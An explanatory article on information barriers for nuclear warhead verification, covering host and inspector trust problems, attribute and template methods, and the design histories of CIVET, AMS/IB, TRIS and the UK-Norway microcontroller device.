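# Verification electronics simple enough for both sides to inspect

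## Why one device must satisfy two parties who distrust each other

Arms control agreements usually give each side some right to check that the other is keeping its promises. Often this is simple, as when an inspector counts missile silos. It becomes hard when the object to be checked is secret, like the inside of a nuclear warhead. Since the 1980s, weapons laboratories and universities have tried to build an instrument that measures the secret object and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail". Both sides have to trust the instrument, for different reasons, and neither will take the other's word that it works. Proposals to monitor AI chips and data centres now face much the same difficulty.

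Treaties between the United States and Russia have largely avoided the problem. They limit missiles, submarines and bombers, and they count warheads through the vehicles that carry them, as Göttsche and Kirchner explain in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (2014). The only radiation detectors inspectors could use under the New START treaty were simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. A treaty that capped all warheads, including those in storage, would require inspectors to examine individual weapons.

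Suppose a treaty requires warheads to be dismantled. The host, the party whose secret item or facility is inspected, presents a closed container and declares that it holds a warhead ready for dismantling. The inspector, the party that checks compliance, has good reason to doubt this, because the host could present a decoy, keep the real weapon and still get credit for destroying it.

Radiation measurements could settle the matter, because plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays that a detector can sort by energy into a histogram called a spectrum. The spectrum's shape depends on which isotopes the object contains, how much of each, and how they are arranged. Kütt and Glaser (2019) point out in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that an inspector could use such measurements to reverse engineer the weapon, so the host will not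 show the spectrum. The inspector may not want to see it either, because, as Göttsche and Kirchner note, the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds both sides to keep weapon designs from spreading.

### The information barrier

The usual solution is an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that takes in the secret measurements and releases only an agreed result.

In a common type of detector, a gamma ray strikes a crystal and produces a flash of light. A photomultiplier turns the flash into a voltage pulse whose height corresponds to the ray's energy. A converter turns the height into a number, and a processor counts the pulses at each height to produce a spectrum. Software then tests the spectrum against a criterion that both sides accepted beforehand. All of this happens inside a shielded enclosure, and only the test result reaches the outside, where it lights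 a green or red lamp.

*Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues, 2001) specified a device for a Russian plutonium store that would combine a gamma spectrometer with a neutron counter and test four properties of the plutonium. While the device measured a secret item, its only display would be a row of green and red lights. For non-secret items, the operators could connect video screens and follow every intermediate step. This open mode lets the inspector see the device working properly on known material before it measures an item the inspector is not allowed to see.

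Even a single lamp can reveal secret information. In *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues express the ideal as p(X|Y) = p(X), where X is the secret and Y is the displayed result. Seeing the result should not change the probabilities an inspector assigns to the secret. But whether an object is a genuine warhead depends on the facts the host wants to hide, so a result that reveals something about one tends to reveal something about the other.

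In a simulated example, a container holds caesium-137 and a second isotope, either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. Which one it holds is the secret, amounting to one bit. When the device accepted a wide range of count rates, its "valid" or "invalid" result could reveal nearly 0.8 of that bit to an inspector whose prior beliefs made the result most informative. A narrower range revealed very little and still provided useful evidence that the item was genuine. A version with two separate ranges, one around each legitimate count rate, leaked heavily at every setting. The host therefore has to check the acceptance rule as well as the electronics.

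### Two kinds of trust

The host's process for satisfying itself that the device leaks no secrets and is safe to use near a weapon goes by the name of certification. The inspector's process for satisfying itself that the device reports true results, and that nobody has altered it, is authentication. (In ordinary computing the second word means checking a user's identity, and some arms control papers use it for checking the warhead itself.)

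The host most fears a side channel, a path other than the intended output by which information leaves the device. Electronics give off weak radio signals as they run, and a concealed receiver might pick up a pattern that varies with the data. Sound, infrared light and the timing of a result could also reveal information. A side channel may be built in deliberately or opened by a malfunction.

The inspector fears a hidden switch, a function that lets the host force a chosen result. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple one, in which code reads the device's clock and inflates the radiation count only during the hour of the scheduled inspection, so that a weapon with some of its material missing passes as complete. The device works perfectly at any other hour, so testing it on known samples cannot rule out such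 a switch. According to Kouzes and Fuller's *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (2001), these tests find bad designs and broken parts but cannot reveal a feature that only a particular trigger activates.

Either side would trust a device that it had built and kept under lock. The conflict begins with who supplies it. Kouzes and Fuller expected the host to supply the device for sensitive items, since the host will not want foreign electronics near its weapons. But the inspector would then be reading the result from a lamp on the host's equipment.

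In Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*, Alexander Glaser, a Princeton professor who works on nuclear disarmament, tells an anecdote about Russian inspectors who visited the United States in the early 2000s. They watched a green light come on as proof that some weapon components were real. One of them remarked that the demonstration had proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery. The complaint is sound, because whoever owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the light come on whether or not the components are real.

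Letting the inspector supply the device doesn't solve the problem, because the host must then examine it before use and could tamper with it while doing so. Vavrek and colleagues describe New START's rules for this situation. Inspectors had to send their equipment 30 days ahead, the host could spend eight hours taking it partly apart while they watched, and the host stored it between visits. Those rules applied to a neutron counter, and an instrument with a processor and software would offer far more places to tamper.

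Both parties therefore want to be the last to handle the device in private before it measures the warhead, but only one can be. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, suggest letting the inspector choose at random among several identical copies. After the measurement, the device may still hold traces of secret data, so the host has every reason never to release it, and the inspector loses the chance to take apart the device that made the measurement. Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that, after thirty years of research, no system had satisfied the host and the inspector at the same time.

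The host insists on total confidence that nothing leaks, while the inspector settles for "appropriate" confidence in the result, which may seem to favour the host. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron think two things offset this. Either party can veto a design, and most treaties are reciprocal, so each party both hosts and inspects. But reciprocity doesn't help when the inspector comes from a country without warheads or from an international agency.

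### What the device should test for

Two methods compete for the criterion inside the barrier, and the choice affects how much electronics the device needs.

Under the attribute method, the device tests whether the item has certain agreed properties. *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (Kane, Lemley and colleagues, 2000) lists six that negotiators had considered, all concerning plutonium: its presence, the ratio of two of its isotopes, its mass, its age, whether it is an oxide, and whether it sits symmetrically in the container. The method is attractive because the device stores no secret between inspections and the inspector can test it on unclassified samples.

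The two sides must negotiate every number. A threshold close to the true value would reveal that value, so the host pushes for a loose one. Weapon designs also differ so much that a range wide enough to admit all of them will admit objects that are not weapons. Göttsche and Kirchner cite an initiative that considered a mass threshold of 500 grams of plutonium. The United States has publicly said that 4 kilograms is hypothetically enough for one nuclear explosive, a figure that Yan and Glaser repeat in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. An object with little more than an eighth of that amount would pass the mass test. Some properties that would help identify a weapon, such as the dimensions of its components, are excluded because no useful range for them could be made public.

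Under the template method, the device compares the item's radiation signature with that of a trusted reference item. The two sides need to negotiate only the rule for comparing the values, not the values themselves. Because the values stay behind the barrier, the device can require a very close match, which makes it much harder for a decoy to pass. The comparison can also be computationally simple. One well-known American system reduces the whole spectrum to 16 numbers, and Kütt and Glaser note that template devices can use simple, low-resolution detectors and finish in minutes, where attribute devices may take hours.

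But the reference item, which specialists call the "golden warhead", has to be real. If the host supplies a fake, every fake that matches it will pass later inspections. Inspectors could guard against this by picking a weapon at random from a deployed missile, on the assumption that a country does not arm its missiles with decoys. The recorded template is also secret and must be stored between inspections. Neither side can keep it alone, because the host might alter it and the inspector might read it. Kane and colleagues mention a "dual key" store that neither can open without the other. Storing the template may be less of a problem than it first appeared. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which template matching could work without revealing classified information.

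Yan and Glaser describe a broad consensus that templates are harder to cheat and suit a regime with many items of the same type, while attributes suit a mixed collection. With either method, a processor sits between the detector and the lamp, and both sides have to trust it.

### The case for few parts

Both parties have to trust every part of the device that must work correctly for its security to hold. Computer security specialists call these parts the trusted computing base. Vavrek and colleagues built an instrument for their experiments from a radiation detector attached to a small computer running Linux. Its trusted computing base includes the detector and its internal software, the operating system, the analysis program, and every library of ready-made code that the program calls. Checking the analysis program character by character would not reveal that someone had altered a setting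 that determines which library the computer loads.

The argument for minimal electronics is an argument for shrinking this list. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A hidden function has to sit somewhere, in circuitry or in code, so a device with fewer parts has fewer places to put one.
2. People can examine a small design completely, whereas they can only sample a large one.
3. If the design is public, experts on both sides can examine it without relying on each other.
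4. So a simple device with a published design is easier for both sides to trust than a complex or proprietary one.

Simplicity is appealing largely because it serves both the host and the inspector, neither of whom wants a "black box" from the other anywhere in the machine. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron listed fourteen design principles for verification instruments. Two mattered only to the host, two only to the inspector, and the other ten, including simplicity and open design, to both.

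Kouzes and Fuller also point out that the inspector must examine every extra feature. Where documentation is missing, the inspector must reverse engineer the part or find some other proof that it hides nothing. To reduce this work, Kouzes and Fuller were willing to give up performance, and suggested that an older processor might be preferable to a newer one full of functions nobody needs. Kütt and Glaser later took this suggestion nearly as far as possible by using a chip designed in the 1970s. In practice, however, Glaser complains that someone always adds another feature, until no one fully understands the device.

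Simplicity is a limited safeguard, as the Russian visitor's remark shows. A device containing only an LED and a battery would be simpler than any genuine instrument, and it would still fool an inspector. Having few parts helps only if the inspector can find out what those parts are. Publishing the design does not solve this problem, because the inspector would still have to assume that the device was built to match it.

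Kouzes and Fuller wrote that reading the source code gives no assurance until the inspector has shown that the program installed in the device came from that code, which means compiling it again with the same tools and comparing the results. A finished chip can't be checked this way, so someone has to examine the hardware itself.

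## How US national laboratories built information barriers

US national laboratories built some of the first information barriers and showed several of them to Russian specialists. Most of the designers wanted equipment simple enough to inspect. But their machines ranged from a bare circuit board without an operating system to a full Windows computer, partly because the programs that interpret radiation measurements already ran on ordinary computers.

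### CIVET

At Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, Sastre (1988), in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*, proposed a way to use secret information for verification while keeping it confidential. The laboratory built a prototype in the early 1990s.

*Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes the CIVET machine, which had a high-purity germanium detector that could separate gamma-ray energies finely enough to tell plutonium isotopes apart. Brookhaven bought the detector, the amplifier and the converter that turned pulses into numbers, but made the digital board itself. The board used an Intel 80186 processor and ran only the program both sides had agreed on.

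All the memory was on four removable cards. The program card held the software, and a working-memory card lost its contents when the power went off. The inspector supplied a security card with a check value for every word of the program. When the machine started, it compared each word with its check value and halted if any did not match. The host kept the template card, which held the secret reference data, but the machine could read that data only with unscrambling data from the inspector's security card.

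This check was better at catching faults than at stopping a determined host from changing the program. Each program word had 16 bits and each check value had at most 8, so on average at least 256 words shared each value. A host that knew the rule could search among them for a useful substitute. Vanier and colleagues also wanted both sides to recompile the program and compare the results, which is a much stricter test.

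The US Departments of Energy and Defense used CIVET on warheads and warhead components in exercises and demonstrations, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, 1999).

A Russian team led by the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics later studied the design, and Vanier and colleagues report its findings. The team liked the simple hardware, the detailed documentation and the lack of an operating system. Its main complaint about the software was that Brookhaven had used commercial libraries and compilers that had no available description. The team also listed ways to cheat, including memory chips disguised as capacitors and a small radioactive label on the inspected item that would trigger a false result.

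### Demonstrations for Russia and the IAEA

The next machines came out of negotiations in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were looking for a way to place secret forms of weapons plutonium under the agency's monitoring. *Attribute Measurement Systems Prototypes and Equipment in the United States* (Langner, Landry and colleagues, 2001) describes a first demonstration at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in December 1997, when the barrier consisted entirely of software. Discussions then turned to building something more robust.

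Los Alamos National Laboratory showed a prototype with physical barriers in June 1999. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) lists the prototype's three tests: whether plutonium was present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1 (as in weapons-grade material), and whether the mass exceeded a threshold.

The mass test explains why attribute machines needed so much equipment. Plutonium-240 fissions spontaneously, and a fission usually releases several neutrons almost at once, so a detector can estimate the mass of plutonium-240 by counting neutrons that arrive together. Kerr, Decman and colleagues (2018) note in *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System* that 500 grams of weapons-grade plutonium contains only about 25 grams of plutonium-240. To work out the total plutonium mass, the machine also needs the isotopic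 ratio from the gamma detector. The electronics therefore had to run two different kinds of detector and combine their secret results before lighting any lamp.

The builders of the 1999 prototype mixed several approaches to give the three parties something to discuss. One half of the machine ran the IAEA's standard neutron program on a Windows desktop computer, and the other ran minimal software under MS-DOS on a small circuit board. White says that the United States had not certified the machine for secret items and that nobody had authenticated it.

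A more ambitious demonstration followed in August 2000. The United States was helping Russia build a store at Mayak for up to 34 tons of weapon-grade plutonium. Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons, but Russia regarded the material's isotopic composition and mass as secret. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* (Avens, Doyle and Mullen, 2001) presents the proposed solution, the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier (AMS/IB).

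The machine tested all six plutonium properties that negotiators had considered in about an hour. For example, the mass had to exceed 500 grams, and the plutonium had to be symmetrical to within 15 percent. To meet the age requirement, the plutonium had to have been separated before January 1997, according to *Methods for Attribute Measurement and Alternatives to Multiplicity Counting* (Kouzes and Geelhood, 2000).

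Each detector system had its own analyser, a small computer that processed only that system's data. The analysers sent their results to another small computer, the "computational block", which combined them and compared them with the thresholds. Only the yes-or-no answers crossed a further barrier to the display. All the computers ran from read-only memory, with programs small enough to fit on a floppy disk. A separate "security watchdog" cut the power if someone opened an enclosure or brought in a secret item incorrectly. The detector systems kept their data in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, so cutting the power also erased the secret data.

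Operators demonstrated the machine to Russian officials at Los Alamos on 16 August 2000. They began in open mode with two non-secret samples, an asymmetric array of plutonium plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. They then switched to secure mode and measured a pit, the plutonium core of a real nuclear weapon. The Russians then picked the oxide sample for a second measurement in secure mode, to see whether the lamps showed the same results as before. The operators also showed that an attempt to breach the barrier shut the machine down, and they invited the visitors to examine the equipment.

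The repeat measurement was a sensible check because it tested the machine in the mode that shows only the lamps, but it could not expose a hidden switch that only the pit would trigger. White calls the demonstration very successful, and Avens, Doyle and Mullen conclude that it confirmed the pit's declared characteristics without releasing secrets. Those are the hosts' assessments, and the remark about the green LED suggests that such demonstrations did not convince every Russian visitor.

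The demonstrations also exposed ordinary engineering problems. Langner and colleagues found that faults behind an information barrier could be very hard to trace, because the barrier hides the readings a technician would normally check. This worried them because a machine in a storage facility would have to run far longer than one in a demonstration. Kouzes and Geelhood reported a problem with the oxide test, which used a gamma-ray peak at 871 kiloelectronvolts (keV). New measurements suggested that the peak indicated nitrogen rather than oxygen, so a machine could have applied a faulty test even if no one had tampered with it.

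The United States certified the AMS/IB for use at its own facility. The system's designers also documented it as though Russia would authenticate it, although the exercise did not include that step.

Russia later built its own machine, the AVNG, from a design worked out with the Americans. It ran the same three tests as the 1999 American prototype. White reports that it used a simple open-source operating system called eCos and had features to help an inspector authenticate it. Russia certified it for a Russian facility, and its builders demonstrated it at Sarov in June 2009.

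### Commercial parts and an 8-bit barrier

Between 2005 and 2008, American laboratories tried using commercial hardware and software wherever possible instead of a custom design. Their Next Generation Attribute Measurement System (NG-AMS) tested plutonium's isotopic ratio, mass and age.

White explains that commercial parts were attractive because customers all over the world had already tested them and neither host nor inspector had made them. If the buyers concealed what the parts were for and chose among them at random, a cheat would have trouble getting an altered part into the machine. But commercial products have many functions the inspection does not need, and their makers rarely publish the designs. Overall, White judges that commercial parts made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate.

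The measuring computer ran Windows XP Embedded and started from a disc holding about 400 megabytes. Two commercial programs analysed the gamma rays and neutrons. The designers wrote a script that imitated keystrokes and mouse movements so that the programs could run without an operator. This was an easy way to reuse trusted physics software, but an inspector would also have to trust Windows, both programs and the script.

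The barrier itself was far simpler. Instead of the earlier 386-based computer, it used a single 8-bit microcontroller, a chip that combines a processor with memory and connections to other equipment. The chip had the Intel 8051 architecture, ran custom software, and sat between the Windows computer and the display. It had very little room for hidden functions.

The arrangement helped the host more than the inspector. A small barrier chip makes it easier to confirm that only the permitted answer reaches the display. But the chip got its data from the Windows computer. If a hidden switch in Windows supplied a false plutonium mass, a correctly working microcontroller would compare it with the threshold and light the green lamp.

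The NG-AMS designers replaced the battery-powered clock, which had caused concern, with two weak radioactive sources, one long-lived and one short-lived. As the short-lived source fades, the ratio between the two shows how much time has passed. The machine no longer needed a component that stayed powered between inspections, but software that could read the sources could still work out the date and use it as a trigger.

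The third-generation system, 3G-AMS, was supposed to address authentication and certification throughout its design. *Concepts for the Measurements Subsystems of the Third Generation Attributes Measurement System* (2012) also describes plans to add tests for highly enriched uranium and high explosives. According to Kütt and Glaser, no prototype was ever built.

### How TRIS compares an item with a template

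Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico built a portable attribute device, TRADS, that used a single germanium detector. Kouzes and Geelhood report that TRADS could check plutonium's mass and isotopic ratio in ten minutes. Because it had no neutron counter, it could estimate only a minimum mass. Sandia's Kevin Seager warned in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (2007) that the mass threshold might have to be considerably lower than the true mass.

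Sandia also had experience with templates. Since 1994, workers at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, had used a Sandia instrument to confirm the identity of pits in closed containers. The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), developed between 1999 and 2001, adapted this method for use by foreign inspectors.

Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, explain how it worked. The detector was a sodium iodide crystal two inches across and two inches long. Sodium iodide blurs gamma-ray energies more than germanium does, but it needs no deep cooling and is good enough for comparing one item with another. A measurement went through these steps:

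1. The operator covered the front of the detector with a tungsten shield and recorded the background radiation.
2. The machine calibrated itself with welding rods that contained thorium. Thorium produces gamma-ray peaks at 239 and 2,614 keV, so the machine could match its channels to known energies.
3. The operator removed the shield and measured the trusted reference item. The machine sorted the counts into 17 broad energy groups and subtracted the background.
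4. It signed these numbers with a cryptographic key and stored them as the template.
5. At a later inspection, it measured another item in the same way, checked the signature on the template and compared the two sets of numbers.

The comparison used a standard statistic, the reduced chi-square, which in simplified form is:

χ² = (1/n) Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here Mᵢ is the measured value in energy group i, Tᵢ is the template value, σᵢ is the allowed uncertainty and n is the number of groups compared. If the two items differ only by about as much as the uncertainty allows, the result is near 1. TRIS confirmed a match when the result was below 4, so the typical difference could be up to twice the allowed uncertainty.

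The choice of groups let the machine tolerate harmless differences between warheads of the same type. Seager's table allows only 1 percent uncertainty around an important uranium-235 peak, but 20 percent around the peak of americium-241, whose amount varies in plutonium. It leaves out two groups. The table has 16 groups, one made from two separate energy ranges, which probably explains why the 2001 paper counts 17. Kütt and Glaser (2017), in *Vintage Verification*, put the measurement time at 30 to 60 seconds.

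### The red and black computers

TRIS put two identical small computers in a welded steel canister. Security engineers call equipment that handles secrets "red" and equipment that handles only public information "black". The red computer collected and analysed the spectrum. The black computer operated a handheld unit with a keypad and a four-line screen, and it passed the user's commands to the red computer.

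A steel plate about a centimetre thick separated the computers and blocked radio signals between them. They communicated by light through pinholes in the plate. While a secret item was in place, only whole numbers from an agreed list could cross. The black side sent a number to select which function the red side ran, and the red side sent a number to select which prepared message the black side displayed. The computers also exchanged cryptographic keys and check values, but only before the red side had read any secret data. As a result, no single fault could release the secrets.

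The canister had to contain radio emissions and also reveal tampering. When a weld cools, its metal crystallises in a random pattern that is practically impossible to copy. Sandia built a scanner that used electric currents in the steel to read this pattern, so an inspector could recognise a particular canister and find drilled and repaired holes. Circuit boards at the ends of the canister carried fine spiral traces, which the machine tested for breaks whenever it started.

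To check the software, the inspector typed in a number and each computer used it to calculate a fingerprint of everything in its permanent memory, including the operating system. The result had to match the fingerprint from an identical machine known to be correct. This check would catch a simple change to the program but would be weaker against altered hardware, because the suspect computer calculated its own fingerprint and could use a hidden clean copy of the program to do so.

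The template signature solved part of the storage problem. The host and inspector each supplied a random number, and the red computer used both to create the signing key. Neither side could work out the key from its own number, so a host that altered the stored template could not produce a valid new signature. But a signature doesn't hide the data it protects, so the host still could not leave the inspector alone with the template.

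Sandia completed a successor, NG-TRIS, in 2011. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2010) identifies three weaknesses in the original. The device that sorted pulses by energy was a commercial product outside the protected canister. The software fingerprint did not cover the contents of a programmable logic chip. Scanning the canister took about 20 minutes.

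NG-TRIS moved the pulse sorter inside. For the canister, Merkle and colleagues tested a method that heats the metal with a flash and photographs the heat pattern. It found all but the smallest of the drilled and repaired holes within seconds. The logic chip played only a supporting role, but making it checkable took a lot of work. The manufacturer's tools could read back its contents, but the inspector would then have had to authenticate those tools, so Sandia wrote its own replacement. This had to allow for data arranged differently at each address.

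### The computers compared

Kütt and Glaser collected the specifications of these machines. ROM-DOS, listed in the table, is a version of the DOS operating system for equipment that starts from read-only memory. An FPGA, or field-programmable gate array, is a chip whose circuits the user configures by loading data into it.

| System | Processor | Word length | Clock speed | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
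| CIVET | Intel 186, FPGA | 16 bits | 6–25 MHz | Custom software |
| AMS/IB | Intel 386SX | 32 bits | 25 MHz | ROM-DOS 6.22 |
| AMS/IB | Intel 486DX | 32 bits | 66 MHz | ROM-DOS 6.22 / Windows |
| NG-AMS, measurement | x86 | 32 bits | Not given | Windows XP Embedded |
| NG-AMS, barrier | 8051 | 8 bits | 12 MHz | Custom software |
| TRIS | 586 | 32 bits | Not given | ROM-DOS 6.22 |
| NG-TRIS | AMD 586, FPGA | 32 bits | 133 MHz | ROM-DOS 6.22 |

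These are modest computers, but they are too large for a person to inspect completely. Kütt and Glaser estimate that the AMD 586 alone has about 4 million transistors. The TRIS comparison needed very little of that capacity because it involved fewer than twenty numbers.

### Why the machines did not settle the matter

Kütt and Glaser object mainly that much of the equipment was closed to inspection. Several systems used commercial pulse sorters with their own small processors and proprietary firmware (software built into the device). Manufacturers often kept the board designs secret too. An inspector could read the laboratory's entire program and still know little about the parts that supplied its data.

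Russian weapons scientists reached a similar conclusion after evaluating Sandia's processor. In *Trusted Processor* (2007), Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues ruled out PC/104 boards, the stackable commercial computer boards that TRIS used. These boards needed an operating system and had several layers of wiring that an inspector could not see without X-rays. The team, mostly from the Russian weapons laboratory in Snezhinsk but with one member from Sandia, wanted two-layer boards, specially written software and a case that opened for inspection. They also wanted the result to appear after a fixed delay, because the processing time might hint at the isotopes in the item.

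They did not expect even these measures to prove that a chip was clean. Any chip might contain a "shadow processor" that could change the result when it received a signal. Their answer was to shield the machine so that no such signal could reach it. But a radiation detector has to let radiation in, so shielding would not stop the other Russian team's radioactive-label trick.

Some later projects postponed the problem. Livermore assembled a neutron-based barrier from a commercial instrument for an exercise with Britain in 2011 and developed it further for joint measurements in 2013 and 2014. Kerr and colleagues write that they left certification and authentication of the system's hardware and software for later development. Sandia later explored designs that gave a single processor less control.

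The rule that the host supplies the equipment was harder to design around. The TRIS user's manual, which Kütt and Glaser quote, justifies the rule on the grounds that protecting secrets is the more important requirement. Seager and colleagues acknowledged that the rule made inspectors' confidence harder to secure than under earlier missile treaties, when inspectors had brought their own detectors.

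The steel canister's welds would show whether anyone had opened the machine, but they also kept the inspector from looking inside, which made a hidden switch even harder to find. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes Sandia's latest version, which puts the red and black computers in separate enclosures and turns the circuit boards so that an inspector can X-ray them.

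## The microcontroller device designed jointly by the UK and Norway

Most of the American machines came from the host's own laboratories, and inspectors then had to find reasons to trust them. In 2007 the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began designing an information barrier together so that a country in the inspector's position could help choose the parts and the software. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) described their project, the UK-Norway Initiative, as the first attempt by a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear one to collaborate on this kind of research.

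In 2005, Britain told a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that it wanted to explore verification with other governments. The Norwegian researchers wanted to know how a country without nuclear weapons could help make another country's disarmament credible.

The British partner was the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes the country's warheads. Four Norwegian laboratories took part, and VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation in London, observed. To comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the teams kept all weapon-design information out of the project. The resulting design contained no secrets, so the two governments could publish it.

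### What the two countries agreed to build

The UK-Norway Initiative's *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (2009) lists the assumptions behind the design. The team expected that both sides would trust a device only if they developed it jointly. It also expected complex computers to be hard to authenticate, and thought that even a successful authentication would be hard to prove to decision makers who lacked technical training. Politicians also have to accept the device's results, which is another reason to keep it simple.

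Høibråten (2011) writes in *NWS and NNWS* that the jointly designed device had to be as simple as possible, modular, robust, portable, battery powered and easy to operate. It also had to be cheap and use commercially available components.

Battery power and common parts make the device easier to trust as well as more convenient. The battery removes the need for a mains cable, which could carry data out or a trigger signal in. Because the parts are common, each country can build the device without relying on the other for supplies. AWE built one prototype in Britain, and the Institute for Energy Technology and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment built another in Norway.

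Norwegian engineers, on the inspecting side, could take apart their own copy of the device, try to cheat it and learn how a correct one behaves, without going near a warhead. Because they had helped design it, they would also know what each component was for, and an unexplained one would stand out. But the host would still supply the copy that measured the warhead, and the inspector would have to establish that it matched the design.

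The modules were meant to help with this. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to swap any module for another and then examine the removed one thoroughly. A host that had tampered with a module would risk handing over the evidence. Norway and the United Kingdom thought that every module except the data processor could be available for more checks after the measurement. The exception is serious because the processor handles the secret data and runs the software, which makes it an obvious place for a hidden switch.

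### The cobalt-60 version

The first version was designed to detect cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope that stood in for plutonium because it presented the relevant engineering problems without the proliferation concerns. The team chose high-resolution gamma measurements, which required a germanium detector, because they gave more confidence in the result and made the device harder to fool. At first the joint development left out the detector and concentrated on the electronics and software behind it.

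The electronic unit recorded the energies of the gamma rays and checked whether they matched cobalt-60. It showed a green light if they did and a red light if there was too little cobalt or none. It then deleted all the data.

### Torland and Luvania

The two countries used both prototypes in June 2009, in an exercise at a mock weapons complex in Norway. They swapped roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state that had declared it would dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs, and Britain played Luvania, a non-nuclear state invited to verify the dismantlement of one of them. In the scenario, the Odin was a 30-kiloton plutonium bomb, but the object used in the exercise contained a cobalt-60 source.

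The dismantlement took several days. At four agreed points, the Torian hosts presented the radioactive component in a sealed container, using a different container each time. Host staff measured it with the information barrier while the inspectors watched, and each time the device confirmed the cobalt. The inspectors also had the other containers checked with ordinary radiation detectors to make sure no radioactive material left unnoticed. Those detectors needed no barrier because measuring an empty container would reveal nothing secret.

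The hosts supplied everything the inspectors used in the high-security area, including pens and numbered notepads. The inspectors could use their own equipment only in a workroom outside it. To the hosts' seals on doors and containers, the inspectors added glitter set in adhesive, which dries in a random pattern that is very hard to copy. They photographed the glitter and later compared the pictures in the workroom using their own software, so they could rely on their own mark and computer even though the seals belonged to the hosts. However, some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal.

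The Luvanian team reported high confidence that the declared objects had moved through the whole process. However, its trust in the information barrier was partly role-play, because the players only pretended to authenticate and certify the equipment. The four green lights showed that the prototypes worked outside a laboratory, but not that an inspector could have detected a rigged one.

The exercise also showed how much the equipment depends on what the host declares. For example, an information barrier cannot test whether an item has enough plutonium if the host refuses to declare any mass. The players learned that moving equipment between security zones takes careful planning. A host would probably let an inspector leave with notes written on host-supplied paper, but would be unlikely to approve a computer or a complex data file.

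In December 2010 the teams held a shorter exercise at an AWE site, with Britain now playing the nuclear-armed state. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a much less satisfactory visit. The inspectors knew the design of the information barrier, but this helped little because the container and the room remained secret. The hosts would not discuss how the weapon container was built, so the inspectors could not judge how well a radiation detector would work on it. They also knew too little about the building to rule out a trick with the measurement, and they never developed a suitable inspection strategy.

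### Whether the first item is a real weapon

Neither exercise solved what the UK-Norway Initiative called the initialisation problem. In its report on a 2011 workshop, the Initiative described this as the question of how an inspector can know that a box said to contain a warhead really contains one.

Seals, cameras and repeated measurements can give the inspector good evidence that the item leaving the dismantlement building is the one that entered, but they don't show whether that item was a decoy from the start. In the 2009 exercise, the inspectors looked at the outer casing of the Odin and received some censored documents about its history. Norway and the United Kingdom judged that such documents had limited value unless measurements or other evidence supported them.

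The two governments expected that even a better information barrier could show only that an item's properties were consistent with a weapon, and could never definitively identify one. Switching to the template method would not remove this problem, because that method needs a trustworthy first item. The non-nuclear countries at the 2011 workshop widely accepted that equipment both sides could trust still needed major development.

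### The plutonium version

The second version tests for plutonium-239 and for its ratio to plutonium-240. Weapon designers want plutonium that is mostly plutonium-239. The longer uranium fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 builds up, so a high ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 suggests that the plutonium is suitable for weapons. The device reports only whether the ratio is above an agreed threshold, much like the isotope test in the 1999 American prototype.

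Kütt and Glaser describe custom modules built from parts anyone can buy. The modules use four circuit boards: one digital, one analogue, and two that supply low and high voltages. An ATmega2560 microcontroller analyses the data. It handles 8 bits at a time and runs at 16 MHz, without a general-purpose operating system.

The American NG-AMS had also used an 8-bit chip, but only to compare finished results from a Windows computer. In the UK-Norway device, the chip analyses the gamma rays as well, so an inspector has much less software to trust.

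The project's developers wrote two versions of the software that do the same mathematics, because Norway and the United Kingdom wanted to find out which would be easier to authenticate. One is in Ada, a programming language that makes the code's purpose fairly easy to follow, but a reader has to trust the compiler that translates it into the binary code the chip runs. The other is in assembly language, which is tedious to read but leaves less room for something to change in translation because it corresponds closely to the chip's own instructions.

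### From gamma rays to a pass or fail

In outline, the measurement works like this:

1. The electronics sort the detector's pulses by height and build up a spectrum.
2. The software looks for peaks at energies characteristic of plutonium.
3. It fits a curve to the relevant peaks, so that it can separate the gamma rays in each peak from the background and from neighbouring peaks.
4. It uses the sizes of the fitted peaks to calculate the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240.
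5. It compares the ratio with the threshold, and the device shows only a pass or a fail.

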